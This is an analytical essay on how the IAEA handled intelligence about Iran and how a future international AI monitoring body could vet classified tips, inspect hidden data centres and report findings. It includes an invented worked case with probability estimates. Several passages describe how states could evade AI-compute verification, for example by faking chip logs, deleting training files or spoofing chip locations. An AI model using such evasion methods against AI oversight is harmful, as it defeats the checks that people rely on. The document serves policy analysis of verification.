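According to a Reuters article by Murphy, the agency wrote in its May report that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Albright and colleagues add that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask. Grossi called this a bad step that went against the spirit of cooperation. Iran called the accusation slander and said the agency had given no proof.

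The archive contained some of these papers, according to Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government. It cited the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters had seen agency documents with comments in Persian. Iranian officials appear to have used the documents to work out what inspectors already knew, so that they could admit that much and hide the rest.

The agency had an unusual advantage because it could compare the papers with the originals in its own files. A match would prove that the papers were real, but not that Iranian officials had written the notes, the same difficulty as with the Kimia Maadan letter. Israel could conceivably have obtained leaked agency papers and added the notes itself. If the word "conclusive" was justified, the agency must have had evidence beyond the archive, but it did not say what.

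Iran made the opposite accusation, that the agency had passed secrets to Israel. The documents Iran presented came from years of work by its Ministry of Intelligence, according to an unsigned encyclopaedia article, *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*.

A genuine letter between the agency and an Israeli official might show nothing improper, because the agency writes to all its members, including Israel, and asks providers about the tips they send. To support the charge, a document would have to show confidential Iranian information going to Israel. Outsiders cannot authenticate such a document without the agency's records, and confidentiality rules prevent the agency from opening its Iranian file to prove its innocence. A denial from Grossi could not settle the matter either, because the head of a guilty agency would also deny it.

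Israel did not need a leak to find the three enrichment plants that were later bombed, because Iran had declared them and their locations were public. That does not settle whether someone at the IAEA passed on less public information, such as staff names or the layout of a hall. Even a sincere denial from an inspectorate's leaders does not rule out a leak, since UNSCOM's two chairmen apparently did not know what American technicians on their own teams were doing.

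### The strikes and the end of access

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's vote. The United States joined the war, which lasted 12 days. Reports of a coming Israeli attack were circulating before the vote, so the finding probably did not prompt it. Many Iranians must still have seen the finding as a signal for the attack.

Inspectors had been due that same day to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had only just told them about, but they cancelled. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

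Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the strikes. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on practical steps towards resuming inspections. According to the state broadcaster Press TV (2025), Araghchi warned that Iran would consider the steps terminated if anyone attacked it or restored the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended. The sanctions were restored later that year. Inspectors returned to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed plants, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

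On 2 February 2026 Iran told the agency in writing that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (Newsday). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, and hit Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields.

In June 2026 the Board ordered Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). Iran did not comply. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to diplomats cited in the Reuters story *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, published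 by The Straits Times. Russia and China can veto any action by the Council.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible". His objection addresses the demand to inspect the plants but not the breach that the Board was reporting. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026 and links it to the closed plants. But the Board made the finding in June 2025, before the bombing, and it concerned the uranium particles. A later resolution, IAEA (2026), describes the finding the same way.

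At the Board's November 2026 meeting, Grossi reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. The four Western powers said that no technical reason prevented inspectors from visiting the damaged plants (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran told the agency that it would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites.

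Before the strikes of 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's guidelines call for inspectors to check such material every month, but they have not been able to do so since June 2025. The agency has said it believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but nobody outside Iran can confirm how much survived.

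### What the agency could have changed

The agency had little control over the events that mattered most. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and in 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which inspectors had used to gain access to the three sites. Iran cleaned the sites and withheld records. Two governments bombed plants that inspectors were monitoring, which ended the monitoring and gave Iran its strongest argument for not resuming it.

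A less critical report in May 2025 would probably not have prevented the war. Four governments had already pressed for a finding against Iran, and Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was alarming regardless of what had happened in 2003.

Some choices were the agency's own. It could have told Iran about the new charges before publishing them, although the Board's deadline of spring 2025 left limited time and Iran had been answering the older questions badly for six years. It could also have labelled each conclusion in the report with its type of evidence, such as samples, accounts, satellite images or information from a member state. Readers could then have accepted the uranium finding without trusting the Israeli papers about implosion tests. These labels would have exposed no source, since Israel had announced the seizure itself.

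The agency's wording also caused needless trouble. It declared the questions about Lavisan-Shian and Marivan "no longer outstanding" while insisting that they were not resolved. The agency meant that it had stopped asking, but Iran quoted the phrase as an acquittal in June 2025. "Closed without an adequate explanation" would have been harder to misuse, at least for Lavisan-Shian.

Better protection of the IAEA's own files might have mattered more. Inspectors learn little from an answer if the other side has already read the question, and Iran may have had agency papers for years before the agency reported it. The agency could have let fewer people read those papers, as Blix had done with intelligence at UNMOVIC.

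In the autumn of 2026 Iran again raised confidentiality, this time as a reason for caution about inspections. The United States had offered a reward of up to 20 million dollars for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wrote to the agency that nobody must disclose, misuse or exploit what inspectors learn. The worry is reasonable, because an inspector could sell information for the reward. The reward might also produce a true tip about where the uranium is, but inspectors could not check it because Iran would not let them in.

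## What an AI monitoring body would be told, and by whom

No AI monitoring body exists, and the two countries that lead in AI have agreed only to talk and to warn each other. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments would open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

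Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. An incident channel carries only what each government chooses to report about itself, and neither government has announced inspections to check the reports.

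Other countries have gone further, at least in their public statements. World leaders called at the UN in September for pacing and coordination. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed this but asked for practical solutions. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit AI companies to their markets only if the companies accept testing and independent audits. That could produce a lot of information from companies that want customers, but little about a secret government project.

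### How three proposals use intelligence

Researchers have proposed ways for states to check compliance with limits on AI. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training a leading model can take thousands of specialised chips and several months. Most proposals therefore involve establishing where the chips are and what they are being used for.

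Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. They would track chips from the factories onwards rather than rely on detecting secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, such centres may be hard to find, and several centres may be able to train one model together. Under such a scheme, a tip that someone had diverted 5,000 chips could be more useful than a photograph of a suspicious building.

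*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not had formal peer review, describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three use technology: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

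Baker and colleagues think that states should do the spying, rather than an international agency. States have spent decades building intelligence services and are used to being spied on by each other, whereas an agency with its own spies would expose its members to a new danger. They admit that intelligence is hard for third parties to verify. A country with weak services might have to trust that the United States and China would watch each other out of self-interest. That trust is reasonable while the two are rivals, but it would be misplaced if they agreed to overlook each other's violations, much as Nixon and Meir agreed in 1969 to keep Israel's nuclear weapons secret.

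The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believe that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, require approval for those above 10²², and prohibit research that makes AI more capable. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern a technical body with a division that handles information from members, including their intelligence services.

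Under the draft, members promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means or to hide violations from them. Any member can request a short-notice challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Baker and colleagues note that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation. States might treat a veto the same way, but it would still keep the inspectors out.

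The draft also requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. This is the reverse of the one-way rule that bound UNMOVIC. Scher and colleagues argue that neither power would accept an agreement it could not verify through its own analysis. The rule would be fairer than UNSCOM's arrangements because both powers would receive the same material, though other members would have no such right.

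The rule would probably discourage governments from sharing the most important tips. If the United States intercepted calls about a hidden Chinese data centre and gave the intercept to the technical body, the body would have to give it to China, which could then stop using the line and veto the inspection. An American official would do better to withhold the tip, or to share only the location and expect little to come of it. Tips about states that were not on the council would be safer to share, so the system would work best against those states.

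Other parts of the draft conflict with the requirement that the technical body withhold nothing from the two governments. The body must protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, yet those governments are the ones whistleblowers would have most reason to fear. Scher and colleagues also suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence alliances, under which nobody passes on shared information without permission from the service that supplied it. The technical body could not apply that rule to an American tip about China and still give China everything it had.

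The draft also allows a state to act alone on credible evidence that someone is breaking the limits, including, as a last resort, through cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iraq in 1998 and on Iran in 2025 as precedents. In both cases the inspected state then shut inspectors out of the places that mattered. The draft would give an inspected state even more reason to do so, because every inspection result would go unfiltered to a power allowed to strike the site.

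The discussion in 2026 has been more about whether states could reach such a treaty at all. In October, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it (*"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). Harris and his brother Edouard had interviewed arms control negotiators. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to make a deal only after an AI disaster that kills many people, and say the technology to verify one does not yet exist. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a long explainer for general readers, takes its main ideas from earlier academic papers.

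If the Harris brothers are right, national intelligence would matter most at the start, as it did in Iraq. Baker and colleagues expect interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to be usable at short notice, while the chip-based methods need years of work.

### What a tip might contain

Tips about hidden AI work could come from the same kinds of sources as tips about hidden nuclear work, but inspectors would look for different things on site.

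| Tip | What it might contain | What inspectors could check on site | What they might not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments | Sales, repair or smuggling records for chips that no declared site accounts for | Whether the chips are there, and how many | Where missing chips went |
| Power and cooling | Satellite or heat images, or records of electricity use | Whether the building holds servers | What the servers computed |
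| Staff movements | Known researchers leaving public work for the same closed site | Who works there, and whether separate interviews agree | Whether staff rehearsed their answers |
| Intercepted plans | Project names, dates and the size of a planned training run | Whether the people and machines exist and the power use fits the dates | Whether anyone carried out the plan |
| Insiders' reports | The location and purpose of a project, or a method of deceiving inspectors | The room, machine or file the insider described | Anything the insider only heard about |
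| Stolen code or logs | Training code, or records of what the chips did | Whether the site's machines hold the same files | Who made the copy, if the site's own files are gone |

A tip's usefulness depends on the size of the hidden project. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling, and its power lines are visible from space. Inspectors who went inside would recognise a large data centre even if the owner had called it an aluminium smelter. But 1,000 chips use only 0.7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could hide. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding groups of 10,000 chips, somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no use at 100.

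By their figures, 1,000 chips running at full speed could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about 12 days. The shortest estimate of the IAEA's wait for the Niger papers is 47 days. In that time, a state with 1,000 hidden chips could complete four prohibited training runs at full speed, or one at a third of that speed. If a provider spent several weeks removing details from its intelligence, the tip might arrive after the training had finished.

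Records of chip sales would help with these smaller projects, because inspectors could compare the number of chips manufacturers had sold with the number at declared sites. The comparison would start from a poor baseline, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred hidden groups of 1,000 chips. Smuggling also involves dealers, repair shops and shipping agents, and a state's intelligence services can approach any of them.

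Tips about researchers start from a fairly short list of names. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. If thirty of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town, an intelligence service might notice, but they might only have taken ordinary jobs at a company that preferred secrecy. Inspectors could interview them, but the draft allows a researcher's home state to oversee the interview, and few people would report their government's violation in front of its officials.

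Baker and colleagues would instead give employees regular private contact with the inspectors and let them see some of what their employer had declared. An engineer who knew a declaration was false could then say so without stealing anything. This approach depends on the violator needing many people. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, but a state might use only a small, closely watched group, and AI systems may take over more of the engineering.

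### What computation leaves behind

Uranium is hard to clean up, and inspectors found it at Varamin sixteen years after most of the buildings were demolished. A finished training run may leave only the model, some saved copies and a log of what the chips did. Staff can delete these files much faster than they could remove contaminated soil. The draft treaty lets officials search people and vehicles leaving a site during the 24 hours before an inspection. That would help keep the chips there but would not protect the files.

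Files are also easy to fabricate. An inspected state could write a log showing that its chips had spent the month on weather forecasts, and a state supplying intelligence could write one showing that the same chips had trained a prohibited model. The IAEA had this problem with the electronic documents on Iran, but it could look for uranium at some of the places they described.

Each of the three technical methods in Baker and colleagues' list could make such records harder to fake:

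- Chips could keep a protected log of their own work. Some chips already have the necessary security features, but a state could try to break them, and inspectors might not trust the company that made the chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to identify itself could make it report a false location.
- Taps could copy the data that passes between chips, for comparison with the work the operator had declared. To capture all of it, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the equipment around the chips, and encrypted data would be useless without the key.
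- Sensors could measure power use and show whether the declared work accounted for it. They could be fitted to existing chips, but give only rough results. Close monitoring might need a sensor for every chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024.

Inspectors given a record of a training run could also repeat part of it on computers that both sides trusted and check whether they got the same result, which would expose a crude forgery. But no such trusted computers existed when Baker and colleagues wrote, and researchers still had to find ways to detect code and data designed to fool a partial repeat. A successful repeat would also show only that the calculation was possible, so a provider with enough chips could do a real training run itself and present the log as its rival's.

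Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods in their survey needed years of research. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technical methods could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress. Baker and colleagues also counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main approaches, with a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related work. This is very little money for equipment that would have to withstand the intelligence services of the United States and China.

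Better equipment would not fully replace environmental sampling either. Chip logs, taps and sensors work only where someone has installed them before the work begins, like the seals and cameras that the IAEA puts on declared material. Swipe samples also work at undeclared sites, but the AI equipment would miss a model that a state trained at an unmonitored one.

Inspectors who reached the basement in time would still find the chips, and the nuclear comparison works best here. Under the draft treaty, having more than 16 chips outside a monitored facility is a violation, so inspectors would not need to know what the chips had computed. Their task would be much harder under a rule about use, such as a requirement that developers test a model before releasing it. A state can also move chips by truck, as Iraq moved its enrichment equipment in 1991. Heavy cables and cooling pipes might then show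 that a data centre had been there, as the traces in Syria pointed to a reactor, but they would not show what it had been used for.

A training method may be the closest AI equivalent to the uranium dust that workers carry on their clothes from a hidden site to one that inspectors already visit. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list. A new method in the code would suggest that someone had done prohibited research elsewhere, even if nobody knew where. But programmers can keep a method out of code they know inspectors will read, whereas workers can't see the dust they carry. An engineer may also find a better method by accident, so the draft asks states to set up a way to report inadvertent discoveries. No government has agreed on a list of permitted methods.

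The model itself would be weaker evidence. A surprisingly capable model might mean that a state had exceeded the limit, or that it had found a more efficient way to train. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two thirds each year. A model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ calculations one year could therefore be trained within the limit the next. The draft treaty also restricts the research that brings the number down, so either explanation might point to a violation. Under an agreement that limited only the size of training runs, the model's ability would give inspectors only grounds for suspicion.

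### Providers that are also competitors

In the Iraqi and Iranian cases, the main providers of intelligence were checking a limit that did not apply to them. Under an agreement to limit AI, the United States and China would be both the main providers and the most important states to inspect.

This gives each of them a commercial motive as well as a military one. A false or doubtful tip could interrupt a rival's work for weeks, and the inspection might reveal how far the rival had got. A true tip could also serve another policy, such as export controls. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). If inspectors followed an American tip about smuggled chips, China could reasonably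 suspect them of enforcing American controls.

Reciprocity would discourage some inspections based on weak evidence, because a government that sent inspectors to its rival's laboratories could expect the same treatment. Iraq and Iran were never in a position to send inspectors to the United States in return. The draft treaty also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. But reciprocity can suppress good tips too, if each government holds back what it knows to protect its own secret project.

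Countries outside the AI race between the United States and China could supply some of the information the two powers withheld. Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies make much of the equipment, chips and memory that AI depends on, so their governments could identify large orders from sales records, without spying. These governments would be less obviously biased than the American or Chinese government, though all three have close ties to the United States. They would know much less about what happened to the chips after delivery.

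### What an inspection could give away

A swipe sample can show that somebody handled enriched uranium without revealing the design of the machine that enriched it. AI inspectors, however, may need to examine what a company most wants to protect, such as its training code and model weights. The code records methods the company spent heavily to develop, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

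The draft treaty would expose much of this. Before a training run large enough to need approval, a state would have to give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data, and the body could ask for copies of the model as training went on. The draft forbids inspectors to remove storage devices or data from the site, and says that states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But the technical body could hardly keep those promises while giving the United States and China everything it received. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

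Some American companies may have lost these secrets already. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an opinion piece written after the 2026 midterm elections, called it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing their model weights. If so, an inspection would harm those companies less than they feared, but they would also have more reason to suspect the inspectors.

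Baker and colleagues suggest limiting what inspectors take away. Software could examine the code inside a sealed system and report only whether the code complied with the rules. Human inspectors could follow up odd results better than fixed software, but they would remember what they saw. An AI system could do the same work and then have its memory wiped, though it was unclear in 2025 when such systems would be reliable enough. Both sides would also have to trust whoever built the system.

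Scher and Thiergart describe a method that does not require access to the code. Inspectors would divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, but could not efficiently join a large training run across many groups. Inspectors would have to check and monitor the equipment, and Scher and Thiergart think fairly small changes to existing technology would be enough.

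This would protect a company's secrets at a site that a state had declared, but it would not help inspectors who arrived at a hidden laboratory with a tip about prohibited research, because a few people could do such research on a few ordinary computers. The inspectors would have to read the code to test the tip, and the state could refuse, claiming that the tip came from a competitor who wanted to see the code.

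## A procedure for classified tips at an AI monitoring body

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body set its own standards for handling member states' intelligence. The seven steps below are one possible set. Recommendations without a named source are inferences from the nuclear cases, and nobody has tried them on AI. The steps assume that the body keeps each provider's information from other members, which the draft treaty would not allow.

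An invented case shows how the steps fit together. Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every group of more than 16 AI chips. Manufacturers' records show that a dealer bought 10,000 chips that never appeared in his country's declarations. The chips would draw about 10 megawatts, and ten undeclared buildings in the region have a power supply that large. If one of the ten holds the chips, and there is no other evidence about which, each has a 10 per cent chance. The owner of one building has registered it as a warehouse for machine parts. A provider then reports that an informant saw AI servers going into that warehouse.

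Gaps of this size are likely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could together trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, so the untraced 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips. The paper's own rough estimate is that nobody could account for around a million chips.

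### Register the tip

All tips should go through a single small office, as UNMOVIC's rule required, so that one office can see everything that comes in. This is better than letting each department take tips from the services it knows, as UNSCOM apparently did, or having providers brief the head of the body in private, which some may prefer because a conversation leaves no document to leak. The office should record each tip on the day it arrives, including what the provider said, what it held back and what inspectors may do with the information. Dates matter because people argue about them later. For example, accounts of how long the IAEA waited for the Niger papers range from seven weeks to more than four months.

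For an electronic file, the office should also compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would settle any later argument about whether the body had tampered with the file, though it can't show what happened to the file before then. The office should ask the provider to state in writing whether it has ever sent designs, software or equipment to the inspected state, because the CIA once sent Iran flawed bomb drawings.

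If an inspector mentions a tip that is missing from the register, somebody is bypassing the office. A cluster of tips in the week before the governing council meets suggests that a provider is trying to influence a vote.

### Grade the source and the content separately

An AI monitoring body should grade the source and the content of a tip separately, as intelligence services commonly do. In 2011 the IAEA instead gave a single grade, "overall, credible", to a very mixed collection of information on Iran. A single grade lets a provider's good reputation hide the flaws in a document. The Niger papers, for example, reached the IAEA from a government with excellent intelligence services, but they named a foreign minister who had left office eleven years earlier.

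Separate grades will matter more as forgery gets easier, because an honest service could easily pass on a fabricated training log or photograph. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and noise, making human informants more important. But informants can be wrong too, and the one at the warehouse may not be able to tell an AI server from any other kind.

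If the provider won't say how it got the information, the office should grade the source "unknown". A middling grade would wrongly suggest that someone had assessed the source.

In the invented case, the office judges that such a report is four times as likely to arrive if the warehouse holds the chips as if it does not. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a chance of 31 per cent. Another official might have estimated two or eight times, which would give 18 or 47 per cent, so the office should also record the range. The LessWrong post *additional research for plan a* reports "substantial uncertainty" about its own model of secret AI projects, and an office with a handful of past tips would have no better basis for its numbers.

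When the two grades nearly always match, staff are probably grading the provider's reputation twice.

### Look for a shared origin

A few days later a second state reports the same warehouse. The office should ask both states where their information came from and, until they answer, treat the two reports as one, since both may come from the same source. France seemed to confirm the Niger uranium deal, but it was relying on the same forged papers.

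The office can ask each state questions that reveal little about a source, such as whether the information came from another service, in which month the state first had it, and whether it came from a person, a picture or an intercept. A state may refuse to answer because the service that supplied the information has not given permission, but that refusal would suggest that the information is second-hand.

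Staff can also compare the mistakes in the reports. Two separate informants might both give the right address, but they are unlikely to misspell the dealer's name in the same way. In the invented case both reports contain the same misspelling, so the second report adds nothing and the chance that the claim is true stays at 31 per cent. If the office had treated the second report as independent, it would have put the chance at 64 per cent and started to believe the claim.

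This step is failing if the office's papers give the number of states behind a claim but not the number of separate sources it came from, as the IAEA's 2011 report on Iran did.

### Collect the body's own evidence

The office could ask the provider for more detail, but more detail from the same informant would not independently confirm the tip. The body should next look for evidence that any state could check. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation already estimates the power and computing capacity of data centres from commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes using such images as one way to monitor future AI agreements.

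Images are useful for a cluster as large as the one in this case. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100 chips need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers but fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small warehouse would stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres and found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis.

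Scher and Thiergart also suggest infrared images, because a data centre's chips run constantly and may keep the building at about the same temperature day and night. The electricity company's records would show steady demand, but the inspected state may control the company.

None of this would show what the machines are doing. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and smelters also use power steadily, and American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. If the body would see cooling towers and steady heat in 90 per cent of cases where the tip is true and 18 per cent of cases where it is false, seeing them is five times as likely when the tip is true. That would raise the chance that the tip is true from 31 to 69 per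 cent.

The analysts should examine all ten buildings without knowing which one the provider named, so that they cannot shape their findings to please their superiors, as Baute believed analysts had done before the Iraq war. The office should also find out whether the provider chose the warehouse from satellite pictures, because if it did, the body's own pictures would largely repeat the tip.

The auditors can test this step by giving some analysts the tip and keeping it from others. If the informed analysts confirm many more tips, they are seeing what they expect to see.

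### Question the inspected state

Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA must let a state respond to its questions, protect the state's confidential information and give it the results, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a guide from the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The draft AI treaty would require a state to acknowledge another member's concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days.

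Five days could be long enough for a state to empty a warehouse. Iran emptied one at Turquzabad before inspectors came. But if the body says nothing until its inspectors arrive, the state can fairly complain that it was never asked for an explanation.

The body should therefore ask the state two questions. The first would be a routine question about all ten buildings. Missing chips would justify asking it, so it would not reveal that a tip existed, though it would give the state some warning. The body would send the second question, about the warehouse alone, with the notice of inspection, and the state could answer while the inspectors were travelling.

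Both questions should be about facts the body can demonstrate. For example, it could ask why a store for machine parts needs cooling towers. Iran could call documents forgeries, but it had to explain the uranium particles. In the invented case, the state replies that a tenant is mining cryptocurrency in the warehouse. An honest owner and a dishonest one might both say this, so the chance stays at 69 per cent, but the inspectors now have a specific claim to test.

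Asking the state a question that contains a detail only the informant could know is a serious mistake. Staff should also worry if the state's answers admit exactly what the body already knows, as Iran's apparently did after its officials had read IAEA papers.

### Inspect

The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA visit a site to resolve an inconsistency in what a state has told it, as the agency's *Strengthening measures* describes. An AI monitoring body with the same right could cite the missing chips as its reason for visiting without mentioning the tip. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice before inspecting an undeclared location, and two hours for certain inspections of declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

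The draft treaty leaves approval of the visit to a council in which China and the United States each have a veto. The head of the body could decide alone, but would then be blamed for every false alarm. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. The judge is the best of the three options, because the judge could read the tip in confidence and the inspected state could not vote on its own case. The state could still refuse to accept any judge, or to obey one. Scher also notes that the chemical weapons treaty gives its members the right to request short-notice inspections anywhere, which the inspected state cannot refuse, but that no member has ever used this right.

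The draft treaty requires both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection to approve the inspectors, which is a sensible safeguard if neither can reject everybody. None of the inspectors should come from the provider. They should use equipment that the body's own technicians have opened and checked, because American technicians reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations. They should also visit two of the other nine buildings. This would make it harder to work out which building the tip concerned and would show the inspectors what a legitimate building with a large power supply looks like.

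When the inspectors reach the warehouse, the chips are gone. The racks made for AI servers are still there, along with the fast cables that let thousands of chips work on one training run. Cryptocurrency mining does not need such cables. Suppose inspectors would find equipment like this in 90 per cent of cases where the tip was true and 3 per cent where it was false. Finding it is therefore 30 times as likely if the tip is true, and the chance that the warehouse held the undeclared chips rises to over 98 per cent. If the inspectors had found no such equipment, the chance would have fallen to about 19 per cent.

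During this step the body should watch its providers as well as the inspected state, because a provider may try to use the inspection to collect intelligence unrelated to the chips, for example by asking for photographs of a neighbouring radar station.

### Report what stands without the secret evidence

The body could publish everything it believes, publish only its conclusion, or limit itself to what it can support in public. It should do the last, making no public finding that would fail without the secret evidence. If it requires a 90 per cent probability of a violation before it accuses a state, for example, the other evidence alone must meet that threshold.

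| Evidence so far | Times likelier if the claim is true | Chance, counted correctly | Chance if the second report counts as independent | Chance without secret evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and power supply | Starting point | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| First provider's tip | 4 | 31% | 31% | 10% |
| Second state's report | 1, or 4 if independent | 31% | 64% | 10% |
| Power and imagery check | 5 | 69% | 90% | 36% |
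| Site visit | 30 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 94% |

After the visit, the body puts the probability that the finding is correct at 94 per cent without counting the tip, so it can publish the finding. The inspected state cannot refute it by attacking the informant, and the body can defend it without discussing the provider's source.

The test also catches mistakes that the earlier steps miss. If the office had overlooked the misspelling and counted the second report, the figure would have reached 90 per cent before anyone had visited the warehouse. Without the two reports it is 36 per cent, so the body would have had to inspect before accusing anyone.

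The starting figure must also pass the test. Here the 10 per cent comes from sales records that the body could show its members. Suppose it had no such records, had noticed the warehouse only because of the tip, and would otherwise have given it a 1 per cent chance. The same imagery check and site visit would raise the chance to only 60 per cent, not counting the tip. The body would need more evidence of its own, such as serial numbers or interviews with the people who installed the racks.

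The test applies to each claim separately. The inspectors can say that someone kept an undeclared cluster at the warehouse, but not that it trained a prohibited model. By the same test, the IAEA could have published its finding on undeclared uranium in May 2025, but probably not its passages on implosion tests.

The body can also report from its own knowledge that inspectors were refused entry. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal as a procedural violation. The body could then report the refusal without claiming that the warehouse contained anything. The IAEA Board took roughly this approach in June 2025, when it found Iran in breach for failing to cooperate.

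### Violations that only intelligence can show

The test has a drawback, which grows as the hidden project gets smaller. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Images would reveal almost nothing about such sites. If the warehouse had held 1,000 chips and the imagery check had been worthless, the same site visit would have put the chance of a violation at 93 per cent with the tip and 77 per cent without it. The body would have been fairly sure of a violation but unable to announce it.

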